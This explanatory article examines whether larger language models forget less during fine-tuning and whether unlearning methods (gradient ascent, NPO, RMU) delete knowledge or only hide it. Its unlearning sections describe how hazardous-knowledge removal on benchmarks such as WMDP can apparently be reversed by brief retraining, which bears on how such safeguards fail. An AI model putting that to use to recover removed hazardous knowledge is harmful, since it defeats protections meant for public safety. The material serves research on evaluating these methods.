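# Do larger language models forget less during fine-tuning, and does unlearning leave their knowledge recoverable?

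## What forgetting, latent knowledge and unlearning mean

A large language model is a neural network that predicts the next token of a text (a word or a piece of one) from the tokens before it. Its predictions depend on its parameters, or weights, which are the numbers (usually billions) that training adjusts. The first and longest round of training is pretraining, in which an algorithm processes an enormous body of text and adjusts the weights to make the actual next token more probable. *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) lists the usual material as all of Wikipedia, thousands of books and numerous websites. Most of the facts a model can state about capital cities or virology come from pretraining. Fine-tuning is a later, much shorter round of training on narrower material, such as medical questions or samples of good customer service.

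Researchers use "forgetting" to mean a drop in a model's performance on earlier knowledge or skills, caused by later training such as fine-tuning. The term describes only the model's behaviour, so the knowledge or skills may still be in its weights.

Unlearning means deliberately making a model forget something. *Negative Preference Optimization* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) gives the usual reasons for doing this: models can leak personal data that privacy law entitles people to have deleted, reproduce copyrighted books, or help someone build a biological weapon. Retraining the whole model without the offending text would work, but it usually costs too much. Gradient-based unlearning instead trains the finished model a little further, with an objective meant to remove the chosen knowledge and keep the rest. Researchers disagree about whether larger models forget less, and about whether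 unlearning deletes knowledge or only stops the model from showing it.

### Why new training damages old knowledge

Training works by gradient descent. A loss function $L(\theta)$ scores how badly a model with weights $\theta$ predicts some body of text, and each step moves the weights a short way in the direction that lowers the loss:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta \nabla L_{\text{new}}(\theta)$$

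where $\eta$ is the step size. The old material appears nowhere in this rule. What one step does to the loss on that material follows from a Taylor expansion:

$$\Delta L_{\text{old}} \approx -\eta \, \nabla L_{\text{old}} \cdot \nabla L_{\text{new}} + \tfrac{\eta^2}{2} \, \nabla L_{\text{new}}^{\top} H \, \nabla L_{\text{new}}$$

Here $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the old loss, which describes its curvature. The first term raises the old loss when the two gradients point in opposing directions, as when a weight should go up for French cooking and down for French history. After long pretraining the old loss is, very roughly, near a minimum, so $\nabla L_{\text{old}}$ is small and the second term matters more. Any step away from the minimum raises the loss, and a step in a direction of high curvature raises it a lot. Fine-tuning may take thousands of such steps. One common measure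 of the damage is the rise in pretraining loss, the model's average prediction error on text like its original training data.

Experiments are needed to determine whether larger models forget less, and their results conflict. The number of dimensions alone does not settle the question. Two random directions in a space with billions of dimensions are almost perpendicular, so the first term would almost vanish if gradients were random directions. But gradients from real text are not random, and the argument does not cover the second term.

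### What "larger" can mean

Model size is the number of parameters in the whole model, regardless of how many fine-tuning updates. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes the original weight matrices and, for each chosen matrix, trains two thin matrices whose product the model adds to it. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, a rank-8 adapter trains 65,536 parameters, while full fine-tuning trains about 16.8 million. Fine-tuning a very large model with LoRA may therefore update fewer parameters than fully fine-tuning a small one. Unlearning can also use such adapters, as in *Towards Robust and Parameter-Efficient Knowledge Unlearning for LLMs* (2024).

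The amount of pretraining data is a third quantity. Off-the-shelf models often differ in both size and amount of pretraining data, and comparing two that do cannot show which difference mattered.

How much a model can forget also depends on how much it knew at the start. Hendrycks and colleagues built MMLU, a test of four-choice questions in 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to law, on which random guessing scores 25%. They found that GPT-3 scored 26.0% with 13 billion parameters and 43.9% with 175 billion. If both versions forgot everything and fell to the level of guessing, the smaller one's score would drop by one point and the larger one's by nearly nineteen.

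Guessing also distorts the count. A model that knows nothing and guesses on four-option questions before and after fine-tuning will go from right to wrong on about 19% of them (it gets a quarter right the first time and three quarters of those wrong the second) without having lost any knowledge. Chance-adjusted forgetting subtracts the amount that random guessing would produce. Forgetting also depends on how well the model learned the new task, since a model that barely learned it had little opportunity to forget. The forgetting frontier accounts for this by measuring the best retention of the old task that a model can reach at each level of performance on the new one.

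### One lost answer, three questions

Suppose a model completes "The capital of Australia is" with "Canberra", but after someone fine-tunes it on customer-service chats, it answers "Sydney". Fine-tuning has changed the model's weights and its behaviour, but we can't tell from the wrong answer alone whether the model still contains the information about Canberra.

Suppose a model gives the right answer again after three training steps on a sentence about Canberra, while a model of the same kind that was never trained on the fact needs forty. (These numbers are made up.) The difference is evidence of latent knowledge, which is information that is still encoded in the model's weights but does not appear in its answers to ordinary questions. If both models need forty steps, the test has found no evidence of latent knowledge.

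A single score often blurs these questions. *TOFU* (Maini, Feng and colleagues, 2024) warns of an "illusion of forgetting", in which a model's top answer becomes wrong while the probability it assigns to the true answer stays the same. The amount the weights change is no better a guide. *Unlearning Isn't Deletion* (Xu, Yue and colleagues, 2026) argues that small changes near the output layer can severely lower a model's task scores while its internal features stay intact. Large changes to weights that an answer does not depend on will not change that answer.

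A strict definition of removal exists. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, ask the reader to consider whether the World Health Organization dates from 1948 or 1949. Let $Y$ be the true answer, $\theta$ the weights after training and $U$ the unlearning procedure. The procedure has fully removed the answer if and only if

$$I(U(\theta);\, Y) = 0$$

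where $I$ is mutual information, the amount that knowing one quantity tells you about the other. In plain words: had the organization started in 1949, and had all the training text said so, the weights after unlearning would not be predictably different.

Nobody can check this directly on a real model, because it compares different possible worlds. It also suits only facts that a model cannot guess from other things it knows, a condition Deeb and Roger state. The fact that Canberra is Australia's capital does not meet this condition, because a model that has lost the sentence stating it may still know that Australia's parliament meets in Canberra, and can infer from this that Canberra is the capital.

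### How the unlearning methods work

An unlearning method starts from a forget set, the material it should remove, and usually also a retain set, the material it should leave intact. The TOFU benchmark by Maini and colleagues supplies both. It has 20 question-and-answer pairs about each of 200 fictitious authors. A model is first fine-tuned on all the pairs and then has to unlearn those about 1%, 5% or 10% of the authors. *Grokked Models are Better Unlearners* (2025) calls TOFU the de facto testbed for the field.

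*The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) instead targets knowledge from pretraining. Its Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) is a set of four-choice questions on biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemical security that serve as a proxy for hazardous knowledge. The set has 3,668 questions in the paper's conference version.

*Beyond forgetting* (Huu-Tien, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) writes the common template for unlearning as a weighted sum of a forget loss and a retain loss. The methods differ mainly in the forget loss. Below, $p_\theta(y|x)$ is the current model's probability of answer $y$ given prompt $x$, $p_0$ is the same probability for the model before unlearning, and $F$ and $R$ are the forget and retain sets.

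Gradient ascent runs training backwards on the forget set. With a retain term, the loss to minimize is

$$L_{\text{GA}} = \mathbb{E}_{F}\left[\log p_\theta(y|x)\right] - \lambda\, \mathbb{E}_{R}\left[\log p_\theta(y|x)\right]$$

The first term lowers the probability of the answers in the forget set. The second is ordinary training on the retain set, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between them. The first term has no lower bound, because it goes to minus infinity as the probability goes to zero. Zhang and colleagues show, in a toy classifier, that an answer the model has already stopped giving still produces a full-size gradient. The weights therefore keep changing until the model outputs gibberish, which they call catastrophic collapse. Maini and colleagues saw gibberish after as little as two passes over the forget set, even with methods that use a retain term.

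Negative preference optimization (NPO) is Zhang and colleagues' repair. It borrows from a method that trains a model on pairs of a better and a worse answer, and keeps only the worse half, which here is the answer to forget:

$$L_{\text{NPO}} = \frac{2}{\beta}\, \mathbb{E}_{F}\left[\log\left(1 + \left(\frac{p_\theta(y|x)}{p_0(y|x)}\right)^{\beta}\right)\right]$$

This loss cannot fall below zero. Its gradient is the gradient-ascent gradient times a weight,

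$$W = \frac{2\,p_\theta^{\beta}}{p_\theta^{\beta} + p_0^{\beta}}$$

At the start $p_\theta = p_0$ and the weight is 1, so NPO and gradient ascent begin identically. The weight then shrinks as the answer becomes less likely. With $\beta = 1$, it is about 0.18 when the answer has a tenth of its old probability and about 0.02 when it has a hundredth. For a simple logistic model, the paper proves that the distance from the starting weights grows linearly with the number of steps under gradient ascent and only logarithmically under NPO. As $\beta$ goes to zero, NPO becomes gradient ascent. In practice, people add a retain term to NPO as well.

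Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU), from Li and colleagues, leaves the output probabilities alone and works on activations, the vectors of numbers that the network computes between input and output. Write $h_\theta(t)$ for the activation at one chosen layer on token $t$, and $h_0(t)$ for the same in a frozen copy of the original model. Then

$$L_{\text{RMU}} = \mathbb{E}_{x \in F}\left[\frac{1}{|x|}\sum_{t \in x} \lVert h_\theta(t) - c\,\mathbf{u} \rVert^2\right] + \alpha\, \mathbb{E}_{x \in R}\left[\frac{1}{|x|}\sum_{t \in x} \lVert h_\theta(t) - h_0(t) \rVert^2\right]$$

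where $\mathbf{u}$ is a random direction, fixed before training, and $c$ a scale. On hazardous text the first part drags the activations toward one large meaningless vector, which later layers have difficulty processing. On harmless text the second part holds them where they were. The method updates only the chosen layer and the two before it.

On the 7-billion-parameter model Zephyr, RMU lowered accuracy on the biosecurity questions from 63.7% to 31.2%, where guessing gives 25%, while MMLU accuracy fell from 58.1% to 57.1%. On Yi-34B, biosecurity accuracy fell from 75.3% to 30.7% and MMLU accuracy fell by two points. These small drops in average MMLU accuracy mask larger ones in introductory virology and computer security. *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions* (2026) still builds on RMU as a main baseline.

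None of these losses contains anything like the mutual-information condition. Gradient ascent and NPO train for a low output probability, and RMU trains for useless activations at one layer. A model could meet either objective whether the underlying facts were removed or only made inaccessible. Huu-Tien and colleagues describe the random vector in RMU as noise that obscures the model's access to the target knowledge.

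### Relearning tests and reference models

A relearning test is a short fine-tuning run after unlearning that shows whether the model regains the removed knowledge faster or more fully than a model that never had it would learn it. Xu and colleagues keep the run no larger than the forget set and draw its data from the forget set, related retained material, or unrelated text. The choice matters because training on the forget set can teach the facts again, which unrelated text cannot do.

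"A model that never had it" means the reference model, which has the same size and training recipe but was not trained on the forget set. It is the standard for true removal. (Zhang and colleagues call this the "retrained model" and use "reference model" for the model before unlearning.) TOFU measures forget quality by comparing the unlearned model with the reference model. For each question in the forget set, it takes the ratio of the probability of wrong answers to that of a correct one, then runs a statistical test on whether the two models produce the same distribution of ratios. By convention, a p-value above 0.05 is a pass. In Zhang and colleagues' comparison, NPO with a retain term was the only method that passed and kept most of the model's general ability when the task was to forget 10% of the authors in TOFU's dataset. A pass means that the test found no significant difference between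 the two models' ratios, so it is still only evidence about behaviour.

Without a reference model, a relearning test is hard to interpret. Deeb and Roger point out that when facts come back after some number of retraining steps, nobody knows whether that number is small enough to show that the model had kept them. They therefore retrain the model on some of the unlearned facts and test it on others that are independent of them. In the capital-city example, one would retrain on the capitals of Peru and Kenya and then ask for Australia's. If the model answers "Canberra" again, it cannot have learned that from the retraining.

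The reference model has to be the same size as the unlearned model because larger models may learn faster. Maini and colleagues report that after five passes each over the TOFU data, the 7-billion-parameter Llama-2 scored 0.98 on a measure of overlap with the correct answers and the smaller Phi-1.5 scored 0.87. The two models differ in more than size, so this is only suggestive, but it means that fast relearning in a large model could reflect either surviving knowledge or faster learning. Reference models are easy to make for TOFU because its facts enter in fine-tuning, so one can fine-tune a second copy without the forget set. For facts from pretraining, a true reference model requires a second pretraining run. However, Deeb and Roger's results suggest that tests on fine-tuned facts may make unlearning look more robust than it is on pretrained ones.

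### The two claims

Some studies find that larger models forget less during fine-tuning, but others find that damage grows with model size over certain ranges. A separate claim is that gradient-based unlearning in large models mostly hides knowledge that further training can bring back. For instance, Deeb and Roger recovered at least 88% of the original accuracy on pretrained facts from an 8-billion-parameter model.

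Even if larger models forget less during fine-tuning, it doesn't follow that unlearning leaves their knowledge recoverable, because the first claim is about behaviour and the second is about what the weights contain. A large model might forget little in ordinary fine-tuning because updates for a new task happen to miss the old knowledge, whereas an unlearning loss targets that knowledge. If large models also store facts more separately from one another, a targeted method could remove a fact more cleanly than it could in a small model, which would make the first claim true and the second false. Small models may also lose large numbers of answers in fine-tuning and regain them within a few training steps, in which case recoverable knowledge would not be specific to large models. Distinguishing these possibilities requires relearning tests at several model sizes, with a separate reference model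 for each size.

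## The case that larger models forget less

The claim that larger models forget less began with work on image classifiers. *Effect of Model and Pretraining Scale on Catastrophic Forgetting in Neural Networks* (Ramasesh, Lewkowycz and Dyer, 2022) reports that when networks were trained on one small task and then on another, the larger ones kept more of the first. *Scaling Laws for Forgetting during Finetuning with Pretraining Data Injection* (Bethune, Grangier and colleagues, 2025) fits a formula to 1,500 fine-tuning runs on language models, in which the damage to pretraining knowledge shrinks steadily as models grow. The 2025 study is the best evidence for the claim, but the image experiments remain useful because they included controls that the language experiments lack.

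### Image models and the forgetting frontier

Ramasesh and colleagues at Google Research used two families of network. Vision Transformers, which use the same kind of attention layers as language models, came in three sizes from 5.7 to 86.7 million parameters. ResNets, an older, convolutional design, came in five sizes from 14.0 to 62.6 million parameters. All were pretrained on ImageNet21k, which has about 14 million images in some 26,000 categories.

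The test used CIFAR-10, a much smaller set of images in ten classes, which the researchers split into two tasks. Task A was to tell apart airplanes, automobiles, birds, cats and deer, and Task B was to tell apart dogs, frogs, horses, ships and trucks. Each network trained on Task A and then on Task B, with no Task A images in the second round. The tasks had separate output layers, so training on Task B could harm performance on Task A only by changing the layers they shared.

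The researchers traced each network's forgetting frontier by repeating the Task B training at several learning rates and recording accuracy on both tasks at many points during training. Each recording is a dot on a chart with accuracy on one task on each axis, and the frontier is the outer edge of the dots. The researchers compared frontiers so that a network's result wouldn't depend on a single choice of learning rate or stopping point.

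The frontier moved outward as networks grew. The 5.7-million-parameter Vision Transformer lost about 6.5% of its Task A accuracy while learning Task B, and the 86.7-million-parameter one lost less than half a percent. The researchers cite an earlier experiment on this kind of split in which a small ResNet lost close to 40%. Restraining changes to important weights cut that loss to 20%, and mixing in stored examples of the old task cut it to 5%. The large pretrained Vision Transformer lost less than that without any countermeasure.

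Longer sequences gave similar results. On ten successive tasks cut from CIFAR-100, the largest Vision Transformer lost 1.8% per task on average and 2.9% at worst. Larger networks also did better on pet breeds, flowers, birds, cars, clip art and photographs of house numbers, although the trend was less consistent for the smaller ResNets. For these datasets, the researchers fitted a power law relating the best average error over both tasks to model size, with exponents from −0.31 to −0.99 for Vision Transformers and from −0.47 to −1.53 for ResNets.

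Average error is a poor measure of forgetting, though, because it also falls when a model learns the task better initially. The larger networks did learn better, with Task A accuracy right after training rising from 95.3% in the smallest Vision Transformer to 99.4% in the largest. The figures of 6.5% and under half a percent don't have this problem, since they are measured against each network's own earlier score.

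### Size helped only after pretraining

Ramasesh and colleagues tested whether pretrained networks forget less only because they learn the first task better. They trained a second set of ResNets from random starting weights, and stopped each pretrained ResNet's Task A training early so that its accuracy matched that of the from-scratch network of the same size. The pretrained networks still lost far less Task A accuracy when trained on Task B, and the larger ones still had better frontiers. Because the researchers matched accuracy only between networks of the same size, the control isolates the benefit of pretraining more cleanly than the benefit of size.

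The same experiment turned up an important restriction. Among the ResNets trained from scratch, size made almost no difference, and the frontier stayed roughly where it was from 14.0 to 62.6 million parameters. (The researchers left Vision Transformers out of this comparison because they hardly work without pretraining. The middle-sized one never got past 75% on Task A from scratch, against more than 98% with pretraining.)

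Frontiers also kept improving throughout pretraining in every network the researchers checked. They improved with more pretraining data as well, although a sixteenth of ImageNet21k was enough to hold the middle-sized Vision Transformer's loss to about 3%.

Language models always go through pretraining, so the restriction to pretrained models does not rule out a size benefit for them. But the number of parameters alone can't explain how much a model forgets, because a ResNet with 62.6 million parameters trained from scratch forgets much more than its pretrained counterpart of the same size.

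In these experiments the forgotten task was itself something the network had learned in fine-tuning. People who fine-tune language models usually worry about knowledge from pretraining. Ramasesh and colleagues checked this for their image models by measuring accuracy on ImageNet21k before and after fine-tuning:

| Network | Parameters | Before fine-tuning | After CIFAR-10 | After house numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
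| Smallest Vision Transformer | 5.7M | 27.2% | 18.6% | 0.9% |
| Middle Vision Transformer | 19.6M | 37.0% | 32.2% | 7.8% |
| Largest Vision Transformer | 86.7M | 47.7% | 43.0% | 30.2% |
| Smallest ResNet | 14.0M | 37.9% | 12.3% | 0.01% |
| Largest ResNet | 62.6M | 44.6% | 20.8% | 0.3% |

After fine-tuning on house numbers, the largest Vision Transformer kept 63% of its original accuracy, while the smallest kept 3%. This is a bigger advantage for size than any in the two-task experiment. For the ResNets, the effect of size depends on whether forgetting is measured as a share of original accuracy or in percentage points. Fine-tuning on house numbers removed nearly all of their ImageNet accuracy at every size, so the largest ResNet lost more percentage points than the smallest (44 against 38) only because it started with higher accuracy.

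### First evidence from language models

Ramasesh and colleagues reported their language experiment in an appendix and called it preliminary. They fine-tuned language models with 57 million to 8.6 billion parameters, excluding token embeddings, on IMDb film reviews for 1,500 steps and then on English Wikipedia for 10,000. The best joint accuracy at predicting tokens in the two kinds of text improved with model size.

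This is weak evidence, for the same reason that average error was. A larger language model predicts both reviews and encyclopedia articles better before fine-tuning, so its joint score would be higher even if all the models forgot equally. The experiment had no matched control, and the researchers did not measure loss on the pretraining text. They also note that the size trend did not follow the simple power law they had found for images.

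In *Memorization Without Overfitting*, Tirumala, Markosyan and colleagues (2022) measured forgetting in language models of 125 million to 13 billion parameters. They count a token as memorized if it is the model's top prediction given the text before it. As training continues on other text, the share of a passage that the model has memorized falls and then levels off at what they call the forgetting baseline, which is higher in larger models. This is a milder test than fine-tuning on a new domain, because the later text is much like the earlier text. *Conditions for Catastrophic Forgetting in Multilingual Translation* (2025) found a similar trend when fine-tuning translation models. A 7-billion-parameter model forgot less than a 0.5-billion-parameter model from the same family on every language pair.

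### A formula for the damage

Bethune and colleagues at Apple measured forgetting as the rise in pretraining loss. They pretrained five GPT-2-style models on web text, with 41 million, 109 million, 334 million, 665 million and 1.27 billion parameters. They then fine-tuned every weight of each model on text from one of 12 domains, including arXiv papers, code, company emails, legal documents and math problems.

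Besides the domain, they varied the amount of fine-tuning text (five amounts from 300,000 to 30 million tokens) and the share of old pretraining text mixed into it (0, 0.1, 0.5, 1 or 5%). With five models and 12 domains, this made 1,500 runs. In each run, the loss on held-out text from the new domain fell, then rose as the model began to memorize its training set. The researchers measured the model's pretraining loss at the lowest point of that curve, where a practitioner would usually stop.

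The results fit this formula:

$$L = L_0 + A\,\frac{D^{\beta}}{\big((1+Bp)\,N\big)^{\alpha}} + E$$

- $L$ is the pretraining loss after fine-tuning and $L_0$ is the same model's pretraining loss before it, so $L - L_0$ is the amount of forgetting.
- $N$ is the number of parameters in the model.
- $D$ is the number of distinct tokens in the fine-tuning set.
- $p$ is the share of pretraining text in the fine-tuning mixture, from 0 to 1.
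- $A$ sets the overall scale of the damage in a given domain.
- $\alpha$ sets how fast the damage falls as the model grows, and $\beta$ how fast it rises with more fine-tuning text.
- $B$ sets how strongly the mixed-in pretraining text protects the model.
- $E$ is a part of the rise that stays the same whatever the model size, the amount of text or the mixture.

The researchers fitted $A$, $B$, $E$, $\alpha$ and $\beta$ separately for each domain, and all five are positive. $D$ is in the numerator because a model with more new text trains longer before it reaches the lowest point of the curve, so it drifts further from where it started. The factor $(1+Bp)$ multiplies $N$, so adding old text has the same effect in the formula as making the model larger. The researchers think some of the parameters are then still used for the old text, and very efficiently, because pretraining has already shaped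 them for it.

For arXiv papers the fit gives $A = 1523$, $\alpha = 0.74$, $\beta = 0.30$, $B = 544$ and $E = 0.06$. Bethune and colleagues do not print the numbers that follow, which come from simple arithmetic with their constants. Suppose the fine-tuning set has 9 million tokens and no old text, so that $p = 0$. For the smallest model, the size-dependent term is

$$1523 \times \frac{(9{,}000{,}000)^{0.30}}{(41{,}000{,}000)^{0.74}} \approx 1523 \times \frac{122}{430{,}000} \approx 0.43$$

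For the largest model, the denominator grows to about 5.46 million and the term falls to about 0.034. With 1% old text, $1 + Bp$ is 6.44. Raised to the power 0.74, this is about 4, so both terms are divided by about 4.

| Model size | Old text mixed in | Size-dependent term | Total rise in loss (adding $E$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 41M | none | 0.43 | 0.49 |
| 1.27B | none | 0.034 | 0.094 |
| 41M | 1% | 0.11 | 0.17 |
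| 1.27B | 1% | 0.009 | 0.069 |

The loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to the actual next token. With the usual natural logarithm, the rise of 0.49 at one end of the size range means that this probability (its geometric mean over tokens) drops by about 39%. The rise of 0.094 at the other end means a drop of about 9%.

Each doubling of model size cuts the arXiv term by about 40%, while ten times as much fine-tuning text only doubles it. In all 12 domains $\alpha$ is larger than $\beta$, so the term shrinks as the model grows, even if the fine-tuning set grows in proportion.

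How much size helps varies a lot between domains, and it helps most where fine-tuning does the most damage. With 9 million tokens of mathematics problems, which are very different from the pretraining text, the same calculation gives 1.04 for the smallest model and 0.08 for the largest. For general web text, the values are 0.10 and 0.03.

The mixed-in text has an even stronger effect in some domains. On arXiv, 1% of old text makes a 41-million-parameter model forget about as much as a 264-million-parameter model would without it. For mathematics problems $B$ is 9,135, so 1% of old text reduces forgetting as much as making the model 92 times larger, though the largest model in the study is only 31 times the size of the smallest. Someone who can get suitable pretraining text should probably mix some in before paying for a bigger model, which is the paper's main practical advice.

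Bethune and colleagues also estimate that the smallest models lost up to 80% of their pretraining progress when fine-tuned on arXiv text. Larger models lost a smaller share, but that share represented more computing time because their pretraining had taken so much more.

### How well the formula fits

The formula's average error across domains is 0.49%, but this is a percentage of the whole pretraining loss, not of the rise in that loss. If the loss is around 3, which is plausible for models this small, the error is about 0.015. That is small compared with the smallest model's rise of 0.43 on arXiv, but almost half of the largest model's rise of 0.034. Even a version of the formula without $L_0$, which ignores how good each model was to begin with, has an error of only 1.05%. The formula is therefore much more reliable for the large rises in small models than for the small rises in the largest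 ones.

As a harder test, the researchers refitted the constants using only the three smallest models and at most 3 million fine-tuning tokens, then predicted the pretraining loss of the two largest models with 9 and 30 million tokens. The average error was 0.83%.

This test also helps with a weakness in the set-up. The two larger models were fine-tuned at a lower learning rate, which by itself tends to reduce forgetting. Each model's fine-tuning rate was one thirtieth of its highest pretraining rate, which was 0.001 for the three smaller models and 0.0003 for the two larger ones. Since the three smaller models shared one learning rate, the trend among them can't come from this difference, and that trend carries over reasonably well to the larger two.

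### Explanation one: less overlap between representations

Ramasesh and colleagues suggest that large pretrained models keep their internal representations of different things further apart. For example, a single output layer with weights $w$ computes $w \cdot f(x)$, where $f(x)$ is the vector of activations that an image $x$ produces in the layer below. A training step on a Task B image $x_B$ adds some multiple of $f(x_B)$ to $w$, which changes the output for a Task A image $x_A$ by that multiple of $f(x_B) \cdot f(x_A)$. If the two activation vectors are perpendicular, this product is zero and the output for $x_A$ does not change. The same intuition applies to real networks, though the argument is less exact because they have many layers.

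To measure the overlap, take a batch of images from class A and stack their activation vectors as the rows of a matrix $f_A$, and do the same for class B. Then $\Theta_{AB} = f_A f_B^{\top}$ contains the inner product of every A vector with every B vector, and the trace overlap is

$$S_{AB} = \frac{\mathrm{Tr}\left(\Theta_{AB}\Theta_{AB}^{\top}\right)}{\sqrt{\mathrm{Tr}\left(\Theta_{AA}\Theta_{AA}^{\top}\right)\,\mathrm{Tr}\left(\Theta_{BB}\Theta_{BB}^{\top}\right)}}$$

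The numerator adds up the squared inner products between the classes, and the denominator normalizes the result using the same sums within each class. With one image per class, $S_{AB}$ is the squared cosine of the angle between the two vectors. It is 0 when they are perpendicular and 1 when they point the same way.

In a ResNet with 42.5 million parameters, the average overlap between classes from different tasks was 0.907 when trained from scratch and 0.466 with pretraining. In the one-image case, these would correspond to angles of about 18 and 47 degrees. Like forgetting, overlap fell with size in both families of pretrained networks and showed no clear trend in networks trained from scratch.

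The match is suggestive, but Ramasesh and colleagues claim only a partial explanation. They did not vary overlap while holding everything else fixed, so lower overlap could be a by-product of whatever actually protects the network. *Anatomy of Catastrophic Forgetting* (2020), in which Ramasesh and his coauthors introduced the overlap measure, found that forgetting is worst at intermediate overlap and milder when the network represents two tasks very similarly or completely differently. On that finding alone, the drop from 0.907 to 0.466 could have made forgetting worse, because it moves overlap toward the middle of the scale. The overlap measurements also all come from image classifiers, so they don't show whether facts in a language model become more separate as the model grows.

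### Explanation two: spare capacity

Bethune and colleagues prefer the simpler explanation that a small model has to divide its capacity between the old text and the new, while a large model has room for both. They offer this as a hypothesis and did not test it separately.

The idea that larger models forget less is appealing because new data should take up a smaller share of their capacity. *Forgetting in Language Models* (Marek, Cho and colleagues, 2026) cites estimates that a transformer can store 2 to 4 bits per parameter, so a 41-million-parameter model would hold roughly 82 to 164 million bits. Memorizing 9 million tokens at an assumed 4 bits each would take 36 million bits, which is 22% to 44% of that model's capacity but only about 1% of a 1.27-billion-parameter model's.

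Marek and colleagues tested the idea more directly. They pretrained small language models on English, then fine-tuned them on Spanish until they reached a fixed Spanish loss. During fine-tuning they penalized changes in the model's predictions on the pretraining distribution, with varying strength. A 6-million-parameter model forgot more English the longer it had been pretrained. When the penalty was strong, the small or heavily pretrained models kept their English but failed to reach the Spanish target within 100 passes over the data. We would expect this if the models were full, because a full model can learn Spanish only by losing some of its English.

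They also compared models of different sizes that had reached the same pretraining loss, and the larger ones forgot less. Larger models also forgot less in a second experiment, with educational web text followed by mathematical text, both with and without the penalty. In that experiment the penalty reduced forgetting much more than size did, which agrees with Bethune and colleagues' finding on mixing in old text.

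A larger model needs fewer tokens to reach a given loss, so the larger models in this comparison had also received less pretraining for their size. The experiment supports the idea that unused capacity protects old knowledge. A larger model usually has more unused capacity, but it could use that up too if pretrained long enough. Most of the models had 46 million parameters or fewer, and the researchers inferred capacity from size and loss without measuring how much information a model held.

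Capacity can't be sufficient on its own either. The large from-scratch ResNets had more than enough capacity for ten classes of small images and still forgot. *Wide Neural Networks Forget Less Catastrophically* (Mirzadeh, Chaudhry and colleagues, 2021) gives a constructed example that compares a linear model with a two-layer network that has no nonlinearity between its layers. Both can represent exactly the same functions, so they have the same capacity. Yet on some pairs of tasks, gradient descent makes the two-layer network forget the first task while the linear model forgets nothing.

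*Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain* (2026) found that a 14-billion-parameter model still forgot catastrophically when its training settings were badly chosen. With better settings, it learned about as much of the new task with little or no forgetting. Together, these results suggest that a model's capacity sets the least it can forget, and the training procedure determines how close it gets to that minimum.

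### Explanation three: smaller changes to the weights

If a large model can learn a new task by moving its weights only a short way, the old knowledge should suffer less. Mirzadeh and colleagues state this as a bound. Let $\theta_0$ be the weights before the new task and $d$ the distance they travel during it. Then

$$\Delta L_{\text{old}} \;\le\; d \cdot \max_{\lVert \theta - \theta_0 \rVert \le d} \lVert \nabla L_{\text{old}}(\theta) \rVert$$

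The old loss can't rise by more than the distance travelled times the steepest slope of the old loss within that distance. Both factors shrink or stay the same as $d$ gets smaller. This is only an upper limit, so a long move can still be harmless if it goes in a direction that doesn't affect the old loss.

Their experiments varied the width (the number of units in each layer) of small image networks, and predate most of the work on language models. On five tasks made by rotating handwritten digits, widening a two-layer network from 32 to 2,048 units cut average forgetting from 36.9 to 26.7 percentage points. On CIFAR-100 split into 20 tasks, making a convolutional network eight times wider cut forgetting from 37.3 to 29.4 points. The wider networks learned each new task at least as well, so their lower forgetting was not a result of having learned less in the first place.

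Adding layers did not reduce forgetting and sometimes increased it. An eight-layer network with 217,000 parameters forgot 35.4 points on the rotated digits, while a wider two-layer network with 269,000 parameters forgot 31.4. For these networks, the arrangement of the parameters was a better guide to forgetting than their number.

Mirzadeh and colleagues found that in wider networks, the weights moved a shorter relative distance, the gradients on different tasks were closer to perpendicular, and more of the gradient entries were close to zero. Any of these could reduce forgetting, but they did not vary them one at a time, so the data do not show which one matters.

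Other research casts doubt on the width result. An earlier paper, *Anatomy of Catastrophic Forgetting*, reported that width made little difference in three kinds of image network, each trained for 30 passes over the data per task, whereas Mirzadeh and colleagues used five. *On the Disconnect Between Theory and Practice of Neural Networks* (2023) found that training to high accuracy increased forgetting, and that the weights still moved a long way even in networks wider than those used in practice. *On the Diminishing Returns of Width for Continual Learning* (2024) reported that the benefit of extra width eventually levels off in simple feed-forward networks.

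*The Importance of Being Lazy* (Graldi, Breccia and colleagues, 2025) offers the most convincing reconciliation. There are different rules for scaling a network's initial weights, outputs and learning rate with its width. Under one common rule, the internal features of a wider network change less during training, which researchers call lazy training. Under another, the features change by a similar amount at every width. Wider networks forgot less only under the lazy rule.

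This is closer to a real test of the explanation than the earlier work, because it varied how much the features changed independently of width. Graldi and colleagues also found that longer training at a reasonably high learning rate pushes a network out of the lazy regime, which accounts for the dispute over training time. That may be why larger size didn't reduce forgetting in the ResNets that Ramasesh and colleagues trained without pretraining, for 15,000 steps on each task.

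This explanation is still mostly conjecture for language models. Fine-tuning usually takes fewer and smaller steps than pretraining, so it may well be closer to lazy training. But the experiments on width used image networks trained from scratch, and larger language models are deeper as well as wider than small ones.

### Where the language-model evidence runs out

Bethune and colleagues pretrained each of their five models on about 100 tokens per parameter, so the amount of pretraining text grew with model size, from 5.1 billion tokens for the smallest to 100 billion for the largest. The effect of $N$ in the formula therefore combines the effects of a larger model and more pretraining data, and the formula can't separate them. It isn't clear which way this biases the result, because more pretraining reduced forgetting in the image models of Ramasesh and colleagues but increased it in the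 tiny language models of Marek and colleagues.

$E$ is 0.05 or 0.06 in every domain and does not shrink with model size. Bethune and colleagues attribute it to the learning rate. Pretraining ended with a very low rate, which lets a model settle into a slightly better solution, and fine-tuning at a higher constant rate undoes some of that improvement. This would happen even if the model were fine-tuned on more pretraining text. So $E$ may reflect the learning-rate schedule more than any loss of particular knowledge, and a different schedule might reduce it.

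Whatever its cause, $E$ makes up most of the predicted rise for larger models. It is almost two thirds of the total for the 1.27-billion-parameter model in the arXiv example. The same formula gives a total rise of about 0.069 for an 8-billion-parameter model and 0.062 for a 70-billion-parameter one. It therefore predicts a big improvement from 41 million to 1.27 billion parameters, but almost none from 8 billion to 70 billion. The second prediction extrapolates to models many times larger than any in the study, so it needs its own experiments.

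Pretraining loss is also an average over all kinds of text, so a model can lose a particular skill without much change in the average. *CapTrack* (2026) measured capabilities separately after instruction tuning and preference training, the usual ways of turning a pretrained model into an assistant. It found no consistent relation between model size and forgetting for most capabilities. Smaller models forgot more in a few cases, most clearly in how they cited sources.

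## The case that forgetting grows with size

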